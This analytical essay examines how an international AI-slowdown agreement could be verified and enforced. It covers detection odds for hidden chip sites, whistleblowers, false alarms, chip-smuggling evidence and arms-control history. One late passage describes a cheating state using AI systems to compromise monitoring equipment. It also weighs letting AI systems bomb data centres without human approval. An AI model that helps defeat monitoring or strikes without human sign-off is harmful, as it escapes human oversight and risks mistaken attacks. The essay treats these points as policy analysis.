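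The cheater in Plan A's scenario has 500,000 hidden chips. At a single site, they would draw about 650 megawatts. Splitting them among 500 sites of 1,000 chips would make them much less conspicuous, but the other parties would need to find only one site to learn that something was wrong. If each site independently had a 1 percent chance of being discovered per year, the chance that inspectors would find at least one within a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If each site had a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of finding at least one would be about 39 percent.

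### Relying on people who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The equipment mostly checks chips that the owner has declared, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around it until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start at short notice, but nobody knows how well they would work.

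A large staff makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project would have a 25 percent chance of exposure each year with a staff the size of GPT-4's, and a 71 percent chance with one the size of Gemini's. If AI systems did most of the research and only 30 people knew about the project, the chance would be 3 percent.

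Fear and loyalty can make the true rate far lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about fifteen years before a defector described it. It had a staff of 30,000, so that is one such defection in 450,000 person-years, about 1/450 of the rate in the invented example. At that rate, even a project with 1,254 people would have only a 0.3 percent chance of exposure each year.

Better incentives could raise the rate of whistleblowing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, so that a government cannot easily prevent them from talking.

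Intelligence agencies can work without the cheater's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. They can also raise suspicions that need to be checked on site. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

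### How weak methods add up

Several unreliable detection methods can be fairly reliable together. If three independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a project, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, so the chance of catching it is about 78 percent. In the same way, a 30 percent chance of exposure each year becomes 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, over five years.

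The methods share some blind spots. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that power monitoring loses its value at the same facility sizes as satellite surveillance. The two complement each other, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity, but a small site with its own generators could escape both. Chip counts, cameras and inspections of known data centres share a different weakness, because they all start from what owners have declared. Friedman lists these baseline declarations among the things that parties to a supposedly trustless agreement would still have to trust.

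Suppose half of all covert projects are in a blind spot where no method works, and each of three methods has an 80 percent chance of catching any project in the other half. Each method still catches 40 percent of projects on average, but together they catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 50 percent, instead of the 78 percent they would catch if they failed independently. A fourth method with the same blind spot would hardly help, so it would be better to add one that could find even a few of the projects the others always miss. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, also recommends combining methods that fail in different ways. For example, external sensors may be harder to fool than reports from chips inside an adversary's own data centre.

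A well-informed cheater will also choose the route that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching forbidden work on declared chips but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the cheater will use a hidden site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat a system's overall chance of detecting a violation as roughly that of its weakest part.

Detection also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. The table below assumes a 30 percent chance of exposure in the first year and a response that takes four months. In the last column, half of all projects are undetectable and the rest face a 60 percent chance of exposure each year.

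| Time the project needs to succeed | Time available to find it | Chance of timely detection if years are independent | Chance if half of projects are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 months | 21% | 23% |
| 3 years | 2 years 8 months | 61% | 46% |
| 10 years | 9 years 8 months | 97% | 50% |

The same monitoring system could work very well against a slow project but hardly at all against a fast one. If it had only one year to find the project, its chance of doing so would be below the 32 percent that deters cheating in Gan's model. Finding the project later might not help if it had already built a system that its rivals could not stop, or had lost control of that system.

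Checks on declared chips are easier to speed up than searches for unknown buildings, because no budget can guarantee that such a search will finish by a given date. Baker and colleagues estimate that parties can make most chip checks twice as fast for about twice the cost, so owners could submit reports for checking every few months or every few days.

### When most alarms are false

Inspectors who look harder also accuse more innocent people. Suppose that 1 in 100 parties cheats, and that a test catches 90 percent of cheaters and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest parties. Out of 10,000 parties, 100 are cheating and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are true. (No treaty has 10,000 parties, but the proportions are the same for companies or buildings.)

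A second independent test makes the evidence much stronger. If inspectors give it to everyone the first test flagged, it flags 81 of the 90 cheaters but only about 25 of the 495 honest parties, so about 77 percent of the parties flagged twice are cheaters. However, inspectors then miss 19 percent of cheaters instead of 10 percent, and the second test takes time.

The tests must also have different causes of error. A cryptocurrency mine could set off one alarm because of its cooling equipment and another because of its electricity use. If the second test gives false alarms at the same sites as the first, the share of true alarms stays at 15 percent. A visit to the building would be a better second test, because an inspector could see what the machines are.

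Governments can disagree about what an alarm means even if they accept all the figures for the test. A government that believes 1 in 5 parties cheats would calculate that 82 percent of first alarms are true, while a government that believes 1 in 100 cheats would calculate 15 percent. An accused country that knows it is innocent will see the alarm as a mistake or a pretext. More frequent testing makes these disputes worse because it produces more false alarms. An honest country that faces the same test every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors are independent.

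After an alarm, the accused country may have to stop work or let foreigners into a sensitive building. After a few mistaken accusations, it may suspect that the real purpose is spying. It will then probably grant access more slowly, which looks like guilt. The United States saw Iraq's obstruction of inspectors that way before the 2003 invasion. If about eleven alarms are false for every two that are true, other governments will reasonably wait for better evidence before they take serious action, and that delay helps a real cheater.

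Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious company or building, and then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, to deter a country from a series of violations that are each too ambiguous for a full penalty. The milder steps suit a system in which most alarms are false, but a fast project could finish while inspectors were still working through them.

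### The evidence from chip smuggling

Nobody has tried to hide an AI project from treaty inspectors. The closest real test is chip smuggling into China. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates the total smuggled at 660,000.

The alleged smuggling is about 45 percent of the estimated total, but that share is not a measured detection rate. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The 660,000 estimate also depends partly on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI had no direct evidence for this rate, so it used a wide range with a median of 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its separate estimate from the grey market inside China, which avoids that assumption, has a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The alleged smuggling could therefore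 be nearly all of the total or as little as an eighth.

Two alleged schemes account for about 250,000 of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In one, American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's data centres. If investigators had missed these two cases, the public evidence would suggest a problem about a tenth as large. The second case also shows how useful a simple count can be, because comparing imports with the chips in the data centres revealed that about 50,000 were missing.

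The scale of the smuggling is a reason to doubt that a treaty could account for 99 percent of chips. Hundreds of thousands apparently got through even though the United States, the world's largest economy, was trying to stop them. According to Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before prosecutors announced charges. A government might similarly know of a treaty violation well before it was ready to show its evidence to others.

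However, the Americans were not trying very hard. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes the responsible agency as underfunded, with an enforcement budget that shrank in real terms while its duties grew. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice what the agency spent on enforcement in a year. CNAS recommended rewards for whistleblowers and software to verify where chips were. Under a treaty, China would also have agreed to the limits itself, and foreign inspectors could visit its data centres.

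In other ways a treaty cheater would be harder to catch than a smuggler. Smugglers need customers, and CNAS found 132 offers of banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Half of Epoch AI's method depends on counting such sellers. A government that diverted chips to its own project would not need to advertise them, and it could use its security services to keep the diversion secret. The smuggling figures therefore don't directly apply to a treaty, even as a lower or upper limit.

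### Finding forbidden research

Limits on research, like those in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, are harder to verify than limits on chips. In June 2026 Scher published a study of how inspectors might check the research limits, but did not settle which research the agreement should ban.

Much of this research takes only a few chips and leaves hardly any physical trace. A server with eight H100s, enough to develop about half of the innovations in a study that Scher cites, draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger, and is more than a thousand times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find. Scher knows of no method that could find all such clusters.

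Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the project if the researchers then tried their method in a large run on monitored chips, where MIRI's draft would let inspectors review the code. Code review would not catch a project that also did its large runs on hidden chips.

Few people can advance the field, and most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The remaining effort could be the most worrying, because a government that sponsored secret research would not prosecute its own scientists.

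Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective against covert projects. For known AI companies, he prefers automated review. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it found forbidden research, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors could also test new models for abilities that the permitted methods do not explain. Finding such abilities would be a reason to investigate but would not prove a violation, because nobody can yet reliably predict how a model's training will affect its abilities.

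Automated review would also produce many false alarms, because permitted and forbidden research often look alike. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 programs contains forbidden research and that the automated reviewer is as accurate as the test described earlier. Human reviewers would then have to clear about 55 innocent programs for every guilty one it flagged.

Automating the research also makes a hidden project harder to catch. Inspectors can interview human scientists, and a scientist may decide to report the project. A copied AI model is easier to hide than a person, and small models can run on ordinary consumer hardware. Scher sees one advantage in automation, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors can only monitor systems on chips they know about.

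### Exercises that would measure detection

Most of the detection rates in this debate are assumptions. Better figures would have to come from exercises in which the organisers know what there is to find. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one such project, on two servers with eight H100s each. The company is installing equipment to check where the chips are, what work they do and which model they run. A government-funded research institute will then try to defeat the equipment with a plan Lucid has not seen, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the company is building, which repeats part of a computation to check that the owner described it truthfully.

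Both projects could show how well inspectors can check declared chips. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its equipment cannot detect undeclared chips and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from sixteen chips to a hundred thousand.

To measure the chance of finding a hidden site, a government could give a search team satellite images and electricity records for a large region and ask it to find every AI cluster above a certain size. The organisers would compare the team's answers with a complete list of the region's lawful sites, including small ones. This would give the detection rate for each size, the time each discovery took and the number of false alarms. A second round could include sites whose owners had tried to conceal them. The test would need a fair number of sites, because if the team found eight out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to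 97 percent.

Rivals might trust the results more if they ran the exercise together. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The United States and China could begin with a search in a third country, where neither would have to reveal its own data centres.

Chip accounting would be cheaper to test. Organisers could remove a few hundred random entries from a company's records, or move some chips to another building, and see whether auditors noticed and how long they took. To test the enforcement of research limits, organisers could choose a harmless technique, declare it forbidden for the exercise, and hide it in some of the programs that reviewers read.

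If two groups separately investigated existing smuggling, the overlap between their findings could also be used to estimate what share of cases is caught. Suppose one group finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first group has found 12 of the second group's 30 cases, or 40 percent, so its 40 cases are probably about 40 percent of a total of 100. Together the groups have found 58 different cases, or about 58 percent of the total. This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both groups tend to find the same careless smugglers, the true total is higher than 100 and the share they have caught is lower than 58 percent.

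## What happens after a violation is found

A government considering cheating has to weigh both the chance that inspectors will find the violation and how other governments will respond if they do. Fred Iklé made this argument in January 1961 in "After Detection—What?", an essay about the proposed ban on nuclear tests. He wrote that even a high chance of detection would not deter a government "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had worked out the argument a year earlier at RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), which considered the reaction of world opinion and the injured country's political and military responses.

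Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. Iklé thought sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up. He divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the treaty, while punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than that. A cheater that expects only restoration can reason, in Iklé's phrase, "heads you lose, tails we're even".

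This reasoning holds only if the cheater prefers the treaty to having none. In the formula for the deterrence threshold, a restorative response makes P, the value of being caught, equal to what the cheater would have had without a treaty. That is a penalty in Gan's model of an AI pause, since both countries prefer the pause to the race that follows a discovery. But a government that values the treaty no more than the race loses nothing by being caught, so C equals P and the threshold is 100 percent.

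Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. In Gan's main example, cheating stops being worthwhile when the cheater faces a 32 percent chance that it will be caught and that governments will respond in time. If inspectors have a 60 percent chance of finding the project, but the cheater expects governments to act on only half of such findings, the combined chance is 30 percent and cheating is still worthwhile. If the cheater expects governments to act on less than 32 percent of findings, even certain detection will not deter it.

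Iklé therefore wanted the injured countries to threaten punishment. He thought they should treat a violation as proof of hostile intentions, give up their own restraint and spend more on weapons until the cheater regretted cheating. He called this a "double sacrifice", because they would have to pay for the weapons and accept a more dangerous military competition.

### Why democracies may not respond

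Iklé doubted that democracies would make this sacrifice. Roberts reports several of his reasons. The injured government may consider other long-term policies more important than answering a violation that has already succeeded. It needs evidence that the public will accept as authoritative and impartial. Some of its citizens will oppose any military response because it could lead to nuclear war. Iklé's example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.

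Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, restated the argument in a 1983 article that President Reagan's national security adviser recommended to the president. The article is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop pointed out that a leader who announces a violation must then propose a new policy, which will probably be more expensive and more frightening than the old one. Politicians who have staked their reputations on the treaty will look foolish. There is usually another round of talks that an accusation might spoil, so it never seems a good time to make one. Each ally can also use the others' hesitation to justify its own.

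Wallop, a firm opponent of the SALT treaties, made the pattern sound more inevitable than it is. In one counterexample, two American administrations insisted for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle its Krasnoyarsk radar, and it did. But this required little of them, since they only had to keep refusing to accept the radar.

Governments may also keep quiet about a violation for a better reason than fear of their voters. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising a violation can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and see more clearly how much it threatens them. Governments that understand this choose which violations to reveal. They may still press the violator in private, but outsiders, including other governments thinking of cheating, cannot easily tell private pressure from inaction.

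### North Korea: fourteen years' warning

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. Inspectors soon found that their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. Monitoring had worked about as well as anyone could hope, since it exposed the violation more than thirteen years before North Korea tested a bomb.

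The other parties had few good ways to use that time. An attack could have started a war in which North Korean artillery bombarded Seoul. According to Roberts, China had made clear that it would not accept sanctions, and Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in the problem. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which promised the North energy and economic benefits in exchange for compliance. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, gave sanctions some of the credit for bringing North Korea's leaders to the agreement.

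The Agreed Framework kept North Korea's plutonium plants idle for eight years. It collapsed in late 2002, after the United States learned of a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003. In September 2005 it again promised to give up its nuclear programme in return for benefits, but in October 2006 it tested its first bomb. Koch and colleagues describe these years as a cycle of North Korean provocations and American concessions. By September 2017 North Korea had tested six bombs.

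Koch and colleagues think the most important factor in such cases may be how much each side has at stake. Kim Jong Il believed his regime's survival was in question, while the governments facing him had other concerns. The freeze probably delayed the North Korean arsenal, and the delay had some value. However, early detection did not lead to a response that could stop a determined government.

### Russia's banned missile

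On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The State Department's annual reports from 2014 to 2017 all found that Russia was violating the treaty, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website. The reports concerned a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States calls the SSC-8. Russia at first would not admit that the missile existed, then later said its range was just under the legal limit of 500 kilometres.

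In 2015 the Obama administration considered economic measures and a range of military ones, but Koch and colleagues found no public sign that it took any. The Trump administration then decided to develop a nuclear-armed, sea-launched cruise missile, partly in response to Russia's violation. The treaty allowed this because it covered only ground-launched missiles. Russia kept the SSC-8, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

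By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the 2,692 missiles the treaty was written to eliminate, 1,846 of them Soviet. Press reports in early 2019 put the number of new Russian missiles at about 100, roughly a twentieth of what the Soviet Union had given up. The violation therefore undid only a small part of what the treaty had achieved. The US withdrawal hardly punished Russia, which could now openly keep the missiles it had built in secret. It also freed the United States to build such missiles itself, which it wanted to do partly because China had never been bound by the treaty.

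### Syria and Iran

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, threatened air strikes but hesitated to order them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks to avoid the strikes, under pressure from the United States and Russia, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried most of them away, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified their destruction.

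Syria had kept some weapons. From 2014 the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Government forces used the nerve agent sarin in April 2017 and launched another major chemical attack a year later. The United States fired missiles at an air base after the first attack, and bombed three sites together with Britain and France after the second, but neither response led Syria to make an honest declaration.

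That became possible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 an OPCW team working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August (L'Orient Today), and Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in late November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW still doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" is possible, he told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

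Obama's 2013 threat to use force led Syria to give up most of its large arsenal, although many people doubted that he would carry it out. Later strikes, which were limited and brief, did not remove the rest. Roberts wrote in 2001 that there were few examples of restored compliance except after a change of regime, and Syria is now another case where it followed such a change.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snap-back" procedure that let a single participant restore United Nations sanctions without a new vote that others could veto. The United States, one of the agreement's enforcers, withdrew in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and then the United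 States bombed its nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snap-back in late August and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026. That conflict also disrupted the OPCW's work in Syria, forcing it to evacuate its team on March 17, according to Arms Control Today.

### Tolerate, punish, match or leave

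A government that discovers cheating has four main options, which it can combine or try in turn.

| Response | What it may achieve | What it costs the government that responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Keeps the rest of the treaty in force | The cheater keeps its gains, and others may copy it | The United States and the SSC-8, at least in public, until 2017 |
| Punish | Makes cheating less attractive | Lost trade, or the risk of war | Air strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 |
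| Match | Offsets the cheater's advantage | Money, and a more dangerous competition | The American plan for a sea-launched missile |
| Leave | Ends one-sided restraint | Any limits and inspections that still work | American withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019 |

A threat to do any of these is doubtful if carrying it out would hurt the punisher more than tolerating the violation. Suppose an honest country loses 2 units a month for a year, or 24 in all, from a violation. It has threatened an embargo that would end the violation at once, but it would lose 30 units in trade. The country would do better to tolerate the violation, and a cheater who can work this out will ignore the threat. The same problem affects a threat to restart an AI race. With Gan's payoffs, a country would rather wait than restart if it thought the risk of catastrophe from a race was above about 53 percent.

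Graduated responses are meant to solve this by giving the honest country a threat it would be willing to carry out. Suppose it can also impose a small sanction, at a loss to itself of 1 unit a month, that has a 25 percent chance each month of persuading the cheater to stop. The dispute then lasts a little under four months on average, and the honest country loses about 12 units, including the damage from the violation itself. That is half what it would lose by doing nothing, so the cheater should take this threat more seriously than the embargo. If the cheating continues, the honest country can move to a heavier sanction, having already shown that it will act.

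This approach takes time. It suits a violation that does its damage over a year, but a cheater who needs only a month can endure the first few steps and still succeed. A patient cheater can also keep each violation just below the level that would bring the next penalty.

Governments can instead try to give up the choice of whether to punish, as the snap-back's drafters did. Or they can make the punishment so easy to carry out that the cheater must assume it will happen. Plan A relies on the second approach.

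### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A would put each country's new data centres where the rival could destroy them. America's would be in Mongolia, next to China, and China's would be in Canada. If the agreement broke down, the owners could also destroy their own machines as they left, to keep the rival from seizing them. Ideally, neither country would need to bomb the other's data centres. The chips would stop working unless the rival regularly sent them an encrypted message to continue.

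Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the rival's reach. These stocks would preserve the balance from before the deal, with about 80 percent of the chips held by the US, 8 percent by China and 12 percent elsewhere, so that both countries would return to roughly where they had started if the deal collapsed. Plan A favours putting data centres close to the rival because distant ones might lead to a war over them, or let one side keep its own. The rival might also decide that distant data centres were not worth the trouble of destroying.

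The arrangement is meant to solve a problem that the plan itself creates by holding back software for years while letting the number of chips grow enormously. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organisation Forethought in July 2026, criticises this feature. It compares the growing stock of chips to wooden structures built to study a nearby fire. If the fire gets loose, the structures make the city burn faster.

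### How a pause could speed up a later race

Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and roughly 600 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040.

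| | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power compared with 2030 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Speed of an intelligence explosion compared with 2030 | 1 | 25 | About 600 |
| Duration, if it would have taken one year in 2030 | 1 year | 2 weeks | 15 hours |
| Duration, if it would have taken five years in 2030 | 5 years | 10 weeks | 3 days |
| Findings a month needed to deter it, if it would have taken one year in 2030 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 19 |

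The last row applies Gan's payoffs and treats the whole explosion as the response window. In 2030, monitoring that could expose a cheater once every two and a half years on average would be enough. By 2040, the parties would need monitoring that could expose one about every day and a half, and they would have only hours to respond. These figures depend on the fivefold rule holding for a ten-thousandfold increase in chips, which nobody has been able to test. If research ran into other bottlenecks, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time, the explosion would be slower.

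An international consortium would decide which of the algorithms that companies published were too dangerous to use. These unused algorithms would add to the risk, because a defector could adopt them all almost at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips for a fast explosion, so there would be more potential defectors. Each would be tempted to move first because it would know that a rival might win within a week.

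How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the build-up could create a new danger.

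### Why the finder might race instead

The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent all this, but Forethought doubts it would work in time. A cheater would first try to compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of AI systems as capable as human experts. It could copy its new models and discoveries to a safe place as it went along, so destroying its data centres a few days later would still leave it ahead in the race to rebuild. It might also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend the sites. Forethought suggests banning military forces from the area and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

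Forethought's greatest concern is that the country that found the cheating would choose not to respond. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. The same fear would discourage China from punishing American cheating by destroying America's data centres, because the United States would destroy China's in return. China would have to choose between both countries losing their data centres and a race in which both kept them.

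The choice would be especially unattractive for China because of the chips in cold storage. Forethought cites Plan A's projection that by 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. If only the cold-storage chips survived, China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth, which would restore a large American lead. The threat is therefore more believable against a Chinese violation than against an American one, and leaders in Washington would know that.

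The punishment would also have to include destroying chip factories and robots, since a cheater could otherwise quickly build new data centres. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against the destruction of most of a country's industry. Presidents and public support for a pause also change over time. A third AI power would make the scheme harder still. For example, if China could reach European data centres but the United States could not, the United States would depend on China to punish a European violation.

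One remedy Forethought suggests is to let very reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat credible and fast, but it would remove the chance for a person to catch a false alarm. If two sides each had a system with a 1 percent chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Few governments would accept that risk, and a mistaken attack by one side's system would probably trigger the other's.

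### More chips or better software

Plan A was published with this danger in mind, and it accepts that the extra chips could leave the world worse off than no slowdown if nobody prepared for a collapse. It supports adding the chips for other reasons. AI has to improve somehow if it is to help with safety research, and better algorithms would leak to covert projects. Extra computing power would also let developers use safer methods that are less efficient. For example, an AI system that reasons in readable text may need more computation than one whose reasoning humans cannot follow.

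The destruction could also be made less damaging. One proposal is to include safer AI models in the cold-storage stocks, along with large numbers of chips that can run only those models. A country would then keep many useful services after it lost its data centres. This partly answers Forethought's objection about willingness, since the punisher would give up less. It does not help against a cheater that has already copied its discoveries.

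Forethought leans towards the opposite design, in which the parties would ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. If the agreement then broke down, the result would be much less explosive. However, AI might become harder to understand, and software is more useful than chips to a covert project because it is easy to steal. Developers could reduce the leakage with better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, or software that runs badly on any hardware but their own.

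It argues for starting this way mainly because the decision is easier to reverse. If software-based progress proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips, although building them would take a while. If they had started with chips and then found that they could not detect violations quickly enough, they would have to destroy thousands of valuable data centres and factories. Forethought is not sure which design is safer overall and remains sympathetic to Plan A. It also worries that the plan would bring China close to the American level in both chips and algorithms, so that China might win a race after a collapse. But it thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of China winning such a race.

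### Collapse in the open

One of Plan A's authors thinks open collapse of an AI agreement is a bigger risk than secret cheating, although much of the debate concerns cheating. The author puts the chance of collapse over the first ten years at about 50 percent, compared with around 20 percent for covert projects. The author expects a collapse to turn out slightly better on average than a successful covert project, but not by enough to offset the difference in likelihood.

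Better detection would do little about a country that announces it is leaving, except to the extent that suspicion of cheating is its reason for leaving. The parties would get more protection from long notice periods, terms that both still like after a change of government, and fewer chips to race with.

The same author estimates a 95 percent chance of a very good future if Plan A goes as written, 50 percent with a cruder ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. Suppose collapse and covert projects together ruined the plan 70 percent of the time, and a very good future never followed when they did. The plan would still give a 0.3 × 95, or about 29 percent, chance of a very good future, which is better than 20 percent. Someone who thinks the future has a 90 percent chance of going well without a treaty would conclude from the same failure rate that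 the plan is worse than no treaty.

### Signs that a threat is credible

A government's promise to respond to a violation is weak evidence that it will, because a government that doesn't intend to respond can make the same promise. Money and legal authority put in place before any violation would be better evidence. Koch and colleagues advise the United States to decide in advance which violations are most likely and how it would respond to them, and never to draw a red line it is not prepared to defend. For an AI agreement, a legislature could approve specific penalties when it ratified the treaty, and fund the teams and equipment needed to carry them out. Support from the main opposition party would suggest that the commitment could survive an election.

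The parties could also rehearse their response in unannounced exercises, in which inspectors would give leaders realistic evidence of a violation and time how long they took to agree on what to do. If an intelligence explosion could finish in two weeks, a government that needed a month to decide could not make a credible threat. Under Plan A, each side could occasionally withhold the "continue" message from a randomly chosen data centre to check that the chips stopped.

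Such tests would show that a government could act, but its willingness to act is harder to observe. How it handles small violations provides some evidence, especially if it responds even when doing so harms its own country. If it has threatened to sacrifice data centres, the threat becomes less believable as more of its economy, including hospitals and banks, comes to rely on them. The rival's behaviour may be the best guide. A country that promptly stops a doubtful activity when challenged probably expects a response, whereas Soviet officials built the Krasnoyarsk radar expecting the Americans to notice it and tolerate it.
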